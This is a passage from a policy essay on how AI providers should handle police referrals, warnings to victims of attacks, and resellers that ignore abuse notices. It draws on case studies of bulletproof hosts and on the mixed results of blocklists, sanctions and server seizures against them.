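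Michael Geist, who also criticizes Bill C-22, objects to creating a regulator before deciding what the regulator will do. He counts about 50 key decisions that Bill C-34 leaves to the cabinet and a commission that does not yet exist (Geist, 2026, *Regulator First, Rules Later*). Much of his criticism concerns age checks, but the same problem affects police notifications. The bill requires the commission to take privacy into account, but Parliament would be voting without knowing how much suspicion is enough for a notification.

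A drafter can answer some of these objections by limiting the duty to threats to life and by penalising companies for lacking a proper process rather than for individual wrong decisions. Penalties for individual decisions would give reviewers a reason to report whenever they were in doubt. The drafter could also put an outside body between companies and police, as NCMEC is for child sexual abuse images. Its staff could include clinicians and could notice when a user banned by one provider makes the same threats to another. But the body would hold a large collection of people's most disturbing conversations, many of them harmless, so it would need strict deletion rules.

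A repressive state can copy this rule, as it can other duties on foreign providers. If Canada can require foreign providers to report to the RCMP, Iran can require them to report to its own police. Limiting the duty to threats against life leaves out much of what such a government would want to know.

### How many alarms would be false

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. A provider has 100 million users, of whom 100 a year reveal a real plan for serious violence. Its software flags 90 per cent of these users and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which makes 90 real plans and about 100,000 false alarms. Reviewers applying a strict test refer 80 per cent of the real plans and 1 per cent of the false alarms to the police. With a looser test, they refer 90 per cent and 5 per cent. The police spend ten hours on each referral.

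In the last row of the table, an outside body checks everything that passes the looser test. It forwards 95 per cent of the real plans and 10 per cent of the false alarms.

| What goes to the police | Real plans | False alarms | Share that are real | Police hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the software flags | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,000,900 |
| Cases that pass the looser test | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 50,810 |
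| Cases that pass the strict test | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 10,720 |
| Looser test, then outside check | 77 | 500 | 13% | 5,770 |

Sending every flag to the police would occupy more than 600 full-time officers, nearly all of them working on false alarms. The looser test finds nine more real plans than the strict one, but it also sends the police to 4,000 more people who were planning nothing, or about 440 for each extra plan found. Many people would accept that if a referral meant a conversation with a trained officer, but fewer would if it meant armed police at the door or 54 days in custody.

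The outside check looks best here because of the optimistic assumption that its staff can tell cases apart much better than the provider can. That is plausible if they can consult police records or reports from other companies. If they see only the text the provider sees, they will probably do little better than a second reviewer at the provider.

OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter are about 800 a year from hundreds of millions of users, a lower rate per user than in any row of the table. Its threshold may therefore still be high, or its software may flag far fewer people than this example assumes.

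### Warning the victims

A referral to the police does not necessarily protect anyone. The psychotherapists' duty that OpenAI rejects goes back to Tarasoff, which California's supreme court decided in 1976. A student at Berkeley had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the student killed her.

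In a computer attack the provider often knows exactly who is at risk, because the attacker types the names of the victim's servers into the model. Suppose the provider in B sees someone using its model to break into a ministry in C. A useful warning would contain:

- the servers and user accounts that the attacker has named, with times
- what the attacker seems to have copied or changed
- technical traces, such as network addresses, that the ministry can search for
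- whether the attacker may still have access after the provider closes the account
- a case number and a telephone number that the ministry can find independently on the provider's website

The ministry doesn't need the attacker's name or the full conversation, so a warning discloses much less about the user than a referral does. A warning also requires less certainty. If checking a false warning costs the ministry €2,000 of staff time and a true one prevents €200,000 of damage, a warning is worth sending once it has about a 1 per cent chance of being right. The threshold should be somewhat higher, because staff who receive a false warning every week stop reading the warnings.

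The provider should warn the ministry before it restricts the account, or at the same time. An attacker who loses access to the model may still have the stolen passwords and may hurry to use them. The provider should telephone, or write to an address outside the ministry's system. The Russian hackers whom Anthropic stopped had copied entire mailboxes, and such an attacker could read an emailed warning before the victim does.

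Reaching the right person is often the hardest part. Like the website owners in the German trial, the ministry's staff may take the email for spam, especially if it comes in English from a foreign AI company. National cyber agencies can help because they know whom to call and speak the language. Since 2023 the American agency, CISA, has used tips from researchers and companies to warn organisations that ransomware criminals have entered their networks but not yet locked their files. It gave more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023. If the victim is abroad, CISA works through its counterpart in that country.

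An AI provider could use the same network, but it should normally contact the victim directly as well. An agency may be closed for the weekend, decide that a small company is not a priority, or have reasons to keep a breach quiet. A list of affected servers sent directly to technicians at the Mexican bodies that denied being breached would have let them check those servers.

A bank or payment service is better placed than the provider to warn people who are losing money to a fraud, because it can delay a transfer and speak to the customer privately. A man on the "Date Bait" list who believes he is in touch with a dating agency may distrust a stranger who tells him otherwise, and a letter could reveal the contact to his family. If the provider has the numbers of the accounts that the ring tells victims to pay into, it can send them to the banks, which can then also protect customers whose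 names never appeared in the conversations.

### When the police are a danger to the user

In 2004 a Chinese journalist, Shi Tao, used a Yahoo account to send details of a government censorship order to a website abroad. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about the account when they demanded it, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. A provider that refers cases to every police force in the world could cause the same kind of harm without being asked.

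Refusing to deal with such police at all would also be wrong. If a user in a country where police torture suspects describes a credible plan to attack a school, saying nothing to the police puts the children at risk. The provider should first ask whether anyone's life is in danger. If the user has merely said something the government dislikes, the provider should not report them to the police. If the threat is real, it should consider whether someone other than the police can prevent the harm, such as the school, a hospital or the intended victim.

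If only the police can act, the provider can limit its warning to the threat, the place and what they need to find the user. The rest of the conversation may reveal his religion, his sexuality or the names of his friends. The provider can also go through its own government, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case. Diplomats can then seek a promise that the user will not face the death penalty, as European states do before they extradite someone. Going through the government takes time, which the provider may not have if the attack is planned for the next morning.

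Warnings to victims raise the same problem when the attacker is the victim's own government. Google has warned users about government-backed attacks since 2012, and Apple has sent similar alerts to people in more than 150 countries. Both companies write directly to the person targeted, and Apple doesn't name the attacker. In October 2023 several Indian opposition politicians and journalists received Apple's alerts. If Apple had gone through India's cyber agency, the recipients would have depended on their own government to pass on the message. An AI provider that finds an intelligence service using its model against dissidents should write to the dissidents or to an organisation they trust.

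A law that makes referrals compulsory therefore needs an exception for cases where the provider has substantial grounds to expect persecution or torture. A provider could abuse this exception to avoid work, so two senior people should approve each use and record their reasons, which an independent reviewer in the provider's own country should be able to read. The exception should cover only referrals to the police, and the provider should still have to warn the person whose life is in danger.

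## Providers and resellers that ignore notices

A duty to answer notices works only if someone reads them. In the bank case, the provider in B may ask the reseller to cut off the ring and get no reply, or the reseller may demand notarised statements from every victim. Bulletproof hosts, which knowingly serve criminals, have treated complaints this way for years, and governments, payment firms and other hosts have tried many remedies against them.

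Police traced the rebuilt StealC network to one such host, Virtualine. According to court records summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine told a user of a criminal forum in 2024 that he could use its servers for phishing, card fraud and anything else illegal except child abuse material and terrorism. The records also describe a "protection plan" that Virtualine advertised in March 2026 for customers about whom police had made an official request. Virtualine would move such a customer's server to a shell company and switch it back on.

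Despite its stated exception, Virtualine hosted a forum that sold sexual images of minors. From January 2026 it received notices about the forum from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, from NCMEC and from a victim's lawyer. It kept the forum online and helped the operators build a second site.

### How bulletproof hosts stay online

Bulletproof hosts used to run their own networks, which made them easy to find and block. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in six countries, reports that they increasingly resell capacity leased or stolen from lawful hosts, data centres and cloud companies, some of which don't know whom they are supplying.

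Some of these hosts respond to complaints by asking for so much documentation that the notifier gives up. Others answer from temporary email addresses. Every large network on the internet has an identifying number, which defenders can use to block all the network's addresses at once. If they start blocking a host's network, the host moves its addresses to a new number, which it can obtain in two to five business days.

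Some hosts also use the names of real companies without permission. In April 2025 somebody registered a network under the name of metaspinner net GmbH, a Hamburg software company that was not involved. *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, an investigation by the security company Recorded Future, links the network to Virtualine and notes that checking the public company register could have exposed the forged contract behind the registration. As scrutiny grew, the addresses moved to a network called Lanedo, which is also the name of an unrelated German firm. The Justice Department now lists Lanedo as an alias of Virtualine.

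### What a seized host's records show

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police seized the servers of MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host registered in Dominica, and obtained more than seven years of its business records. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used these records in *Platforms in Everything* to study how the company worked.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace in which 14 outside merchants offered servers from lawful hosts, and it kept 20 per cent of each sale. It had no address ranges of its own. The servers came from 394 companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the servers sold for abuse, but the merchants had hundreds of alternatives if one of the fifteen objected.

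Servers that allowed abuse typically cost only 40 to 54 per cent more than similar servers that did not. Customers paid in advance, so they lost money if the lawful host shut down a server early. Those who wanted the riskiest kind of server limited this risk by renting for short periods, typically 31 days. About 19 per cent of these servers closed early, and the median loss was six days' rent. If that median is typical, the expected loss was about one day's rent per rental, too little to deter customers.

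MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the whole period and made about $280,000 before paying for staff and offices. A 9 per cent rise in its costs would have eliminated that profit, so Noroozian and colleagues suggest raising such a host's costs. But MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing site that distributed child sexual abuse material, left almost $400,000 in server bills unpaid and made a profit of about $4.4 million. They might have kept an unprofitable host going to serve that site.

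### What happened after each countermeasure

*Blocklists* missed most of MaxiDed's servers. In 2016 its customers used 985 internet addresses. Noroozian and colleagues could check four lists for that year, and the best contained 85 of the addresses and the others 29 or fewer. One list did better with domain names in 2017, containing 696 of 3,573. Blocking a whole network catches more but also cuts off lawful sites on it. CISA suggests that internet companies agree to block a network's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then ask its operator to confirm that the abusers have gone. If the operator has done nothing, they block the addresses again. CISA also recommends a channel for people whose traffic a filter has blocked by mistake.

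*Pressure on upstream networks* has had mixed results. A host needs larger networks to carry its traffic, and these can drop it. After a report in July 2024 linked the Russian host Aeza to a disinformation campaign, the British company DataCamp ended its contract with Aeza. Aeza moved to aurologic, a German network, which in autumn 2025 still carried about half of the address ranges of Aeza's British company. According to Recorded Future, aurologic's chief executive told journalists that he would have no sales left if he threw everyone out, and that he waits for the authorities to contact him. He denies that his company has a considerable history of supporting bulletproof hosts. Under German and EU law, a network generally doesn't have to monitor its customers. Another host that Recorded Future examined depended on aurologic for all eleven of its address ranges, so losing aurologic would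 have disrupted it badly, at least until it found another network.

Payment firms can make the business harder to run but may not end it. PayPal became difficult for MaxiDed to use in 2015, and the company abandoned it in early 2018. By then Bitcoin was close to overtaking the online payment service WebMoney as MaxiDed's largest source of revenue. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) examined services that flood websites with traffic for a fee and found that one of them collected 99.4 per cent of its revenue through PayPal, so losing PayPal would then have been a disaster for such a service. However, Noroozian and colleagues cite a later study of a similar service that lost its regulated payment channel and stayed profitable, though less so, by switching to cryptocurrency.

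*Sanctions* freeze a company's assets and forbid people in the sanctioning country to do business with it. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned the owners of Stark Industries, a host linked to Russian cyberattacks. Recorded Future (2025) found that Stark had begun moving its Russian infrastructure to another company by 10 April, and that the press reported the coming sanctions twelve days before the EU imposed them. Stark then continued under a new name, controlled by a Dutch company. Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) concluded that the sanctions had done little to stop it.

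The United States sanctioned three Russian hosts or groups of hosts in 2025. The first was Zservers, in February, for its links to the ransomware group LockBit, according to Daily Security Review's *Aeza Group Sanctioned by U.S. Treasury for Enabling Cybercriminal Infrastructure*. Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline the same week. The United States sanctioned Aeza on 1 July. Within 24 hours, Aeza began transferring its American IP addresses to a Serbian company registered only hours after the announcement. By 20 July, more addresses were moving to Hypercore, a British company, according to the security firm Silent Push.

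In November the United States and Britain also sanctioned Hypercore. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), they targeted two individuals too, one of whom the American authorities accused of setting up new companies and payment methods for Aeza. Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops* describes action that month against a third host, Media Land, its director and several associates. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) points out that the EU had taken no action against Aeza by December, although Aeza had operated servers in Europe.

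Aeza kept operating after the second round of sanctions. *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026) reports that investigators found its infrastructure under new names in October 2026, and that it had grown from 6,400 to 137,000 addresses in four years. Some of that growth predates the sanctions, and it might have been faster without them. The figures don't show how much each new company and payment method added to Aeza's costs.

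*Seizures* are the most forceful measure, and their effect depends on what the police take. The seizure of MaxiDed's servers, together with two arrests, ended the marketplace, but its merchants lost little and could offer their servers elsewhere. In October 2026, American authorities seized only Virtualine's main web address. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, warned that this does not prove the operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). StealC's use of Virtualine suggests that some customers were still online in November.

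Authorities can give a host less time to prepare by seizing its servers before announcing sanctions. In May 2026, European police dismantled First VPN Service, which helped ransomware gangs hide their location, and the United States sanctioned it in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). Because the servers had already been taken, the operator could not use the sanctions announcement as a signal to move them.

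Forceful measures can also hit the wrong target. At the request of American authorities, Dutch police seized a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that provides email and websites to activists. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* says the seizure raised questions about how exposed European services are to American law. An impatient investigator may mistake a service that keeps little data in order to protect dissidents for one that protects criminals.

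### Telling unwilling companies from overwhelmed ones

*Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes hosts that remove harmful material within hours, hosts that respond slowly and selectively, and bulletproof hosts that appear to ignore every notice. Whether a company is negligent or complicit matters for penalties and for deciding whether to offer it help, though the victim's loss is the same either way. Four signs help distinguish negligence from complicity, but most can have an innocent explanation.

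| Sign of bad faith | Example from hosting | Possible innocent explanation | What it would look like in an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing to criminals | Virtualine's offers on criminal forums | A rival forged the advertisement | Advertisements for fraud or a promise to ignore police |
| Demands for needless documents | Paperwork that prevents any action | Caution after false complaints | A court order required before anyone will disable a key |
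| The same abuse after a precise notice | Virtualine kept the forum and helped it expand | The abuser returned through a new account | The same customer keeps sending the reported requests |
| False contact details | Networks registered in other firms' names | An outdated entry | An invented company, or an address that never answers |

Marketing to criminals is the strongest sign because it shows what the company intends. The other signs should count only in combination, and only after the company has had a chance to explain. A demand for a court order, for example, is a bad sign only if the notifier merely wants the company to look at an account.

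The number of notices a reseller receives is hard to interpret without knowing how many customers it has. A reseller with 200 users that receives 20 notices about the same three people and does nothing is much more suspicious than one with 10,000 users that receives 20 notices about 20 different people and closes every account.

A notifier can test whether a company is able to respond by asking it to disable a single API key, which any business that runs a model can do, even a one-person firm. The company may truthfully say that it has no logs, or that nobody there reads the notifier's language. But if it still won't disable the key after a second notice, a translation and a telephone call, lack of capacity is no longer a convincing explanation.

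### AI services with similar features

Resellers that hide their users are most like MaxiDed's merchants, because they buy access from a lawful company and pass it on. Hiding users doesn't by itself make a reseller criminal, since the known customers of the sellers that Zhang and colleagues studied were scientists. Returning after a ban, as the operator of the covert platform for scientists did, is stronger evidence of bad faith, and using stolen keys, as the Storm-2139 network did, is stronger still.

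Other services advertise directly to criminals. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported on two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT, a brand associated with criminal AI since 2023. Their sellers had added instructions to existing models. One chatbot ran on xAI's Grok, so xAI could have used a notice to find the seller's account. The other ran on Mixtral, a downloadable model from Mistral, which could do nothing about a copy running elsewhere. In September 2026 TRM Labs announced that it had helped Microsoft disrupt EvilTokens, which TRM Labs describes as an AI-powered cybercrime service.

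Small companies that host downloadable models are harder to judge. A firm with three employees may offer a model without safeguards because it sells to novelists or security testers, and it may leave a notice unanswered because nobody checks the inbox at weekends. Some people who run models don't know that strangers are using them. In January 2026 Pillar Security, another security company, described a marketplace selling access to models on other people's badly protected machines. The owners of those machines are victims, and the notice should go to the marketplace as well as to them.

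### Checking who the customer is

CISA recommends that internet companies collect and check customers' names, bank details and company records before leasing them infrastructure. It suggests confirming a new customer's bank account with a one-cent payment from the customer. It also suggests having the customer send a code back to the company, because some bulletproof hosts use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. These checks are cheap. Comparing a contract with the company register can also help, judging by the metaspinner case.

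In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. The department could have exempted companies with an adequate programme against abuse. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

The proposal covered rented computers on which customers run software of their choice. It would have applied to a ring that rented a machine to run a downloadable model, but probably not to one that sent requests to a finished model through an API. The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump immediately revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which supported the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an order from Trump's first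 term, which the revocation did not affect.

The proposal applied to foreign customers, but a company has to ask all its customers where they are from to find out which ones are foreign. The identity documents it collects are a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. A journalist in a repressive country may reasonably refuse to send a passport to a small reseller. If only American companies have to ask, customers who don't want to answer can go to a competitor abroad.

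Identity checks also fail against stolen keys, because the real account holder has already passed the check. A ring can also pay someone to register for it, though the police would then at least have a name to start from.

Checking only the riskiest customers avoids much of the cost. Suppose a provider opens a million accounts a year, 10,000 of them for abusers. Each check costs €2, and checks stop half of the abusers checked. Checking everyone costs €2 million, or €400 for each abuser stopped. If the provider checks only the 20,000 accounts that resell access or send very large numbers of requests, and 2,000 of the abusers are among them, it spends €40,000, or €40 for each abuser stopped. It lets through 4,000 abusers that checking everyone would have stopped, but it spares 980,000 customers from having to provide documents.

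In the bank case, the reseller is the obvious customer to check. The provider could require the reseller to be a registered company, name a person who can disable a user at any hour, and provide an identifier for each end user. The reseller would not have to send the provider its users' passports.

### From public naming to sanctions

If a company still ignores precise notices, others can put increasing pressure on it.

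| Measure | When it fits | Who takes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | The company has ignored two precise notices about the same customer | A regulator or an industry body | Criminals may treat it as an advertisement |
| Upstream cut-off | The abuse continues after a warning | The model provider, cloud company or payment firm | Honest customers lose access |
| Fine | The company has broken a legal duty and has assets within reach | A regulator or court | Hard to collect abroad |
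| Market exclusion | The company refuses to comply despite fines | A government, through internet companies and app stores | Users elsewhere can still attack people in the country |
| Sanctions | The company knowingly serves serious criminals | A government, preferably with others | The owners can open a new company |

Publicly naming the worst providers works on companies that have a reputation to lose. *Security Reputation Metrics* (2023) describes how researchers measured which hosts in the Netherlands had the worst abuse, and how local authorities helped use the results to push the market towards better security. Such comparisons have to account for company size, or the largest companies will look worst. Naming doesn't work on a host like Virtualine, which boasted in 2025 about how much abuse it had ignored.

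Cutting off supply is the most promising measure against AI resellers, because they have fewer suppliers than MaxiDed's merchants had. A reseller can buy access to a leading proprietary model only from its developer and a few cloud platforms. If they all refuse to supply it, the reseller has no lawful source for that model. It may still use stolen keys, false accounts or a downloadable model. Stolen keys cost very little, so raising the reseller's expenses may not hurt it much. The provider should give the reseller's honest customers a few days to move to another service, unless people are in immediate danger. It should also explain how the reseller can regain access.

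Fines put little pressure on companies without local assets, as Ofcom has found. Market exclusion is also limited, because if country C blocks the reseller, as Indonesia blocked Grok, the ring in country A can still use it.

Sanctions should be the last resort because they can destroy a business without a trial. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* concludes from the Stark case that sanctions by one region are not enough. Governments would probably achieve more by imposing sanctions on the same day, covering the likely successor companies, and arranging for police to seize the servers before the sanctions are announced.

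The measures need not come in this order. A company that has only neglected its inbox should get a warning and time to improve. If a service openly sells its model for bank fraud, naming it and waiting 30 days gives it time to move. In such cases police should go straight to seizure. A court should check the evidence, and lawful users should have a quick way to recover their data.

### Where the comparison with bulletproof hosts fails

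Two thirds of MaxiDed's paying customers had bought a server that allowed abuse. A large AI provider, by contrast, earns its money from ordinary users and companies, and a reputation for helping fraudsters would drive many of them away. It also bans millions of accounts on its own initiative. If it misses the bank's notice, the cause is more likely to be a poor reporting page or too few staff than a wish to protect the ring. If such a provider were blocked for 90 days, as CISA suggests for bulletproof hosts, hospitals and schools would lose service because the provider was slow to reply.

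A well-meaning provider can still respond poorly, however. Recorded Future describes how aurologic could comply with German law while its network carried hosts that repeatedly appeared in investigations. Similarly, an AI provider could answer each notice on time and still renew the contract of a reseller that accounts for half of the notices. A duty should therefore require the provider to review a business customer after several confirmed notices, even if the provider has dealt with each one.

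Small hosts of downloadable models need lighter duties, but exempting them would attract the customers whom larger companies reject. The rules could require anyone who sells model access to strangers to publish a working contact address, acknowledge notices within one working day and be able to disable a single access key. A small host should also keep account details and times of use for a few months. It could share a desk for urgent notices with similar companies, and it would not need to publish threat reports or appoint a representative in every country.

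The national cyber agency could help such a host translate notices and check who sent them. A first failure to respond should lead to advice. If the host ignores a second notice about the same customer after receiving help, the ordinary penalties should apply. People who unknowingly expose a model on a home computer should have no duty to respond to notices. Their internet company can warn them, as it would about an infected camera, and tell them how to close the connection.
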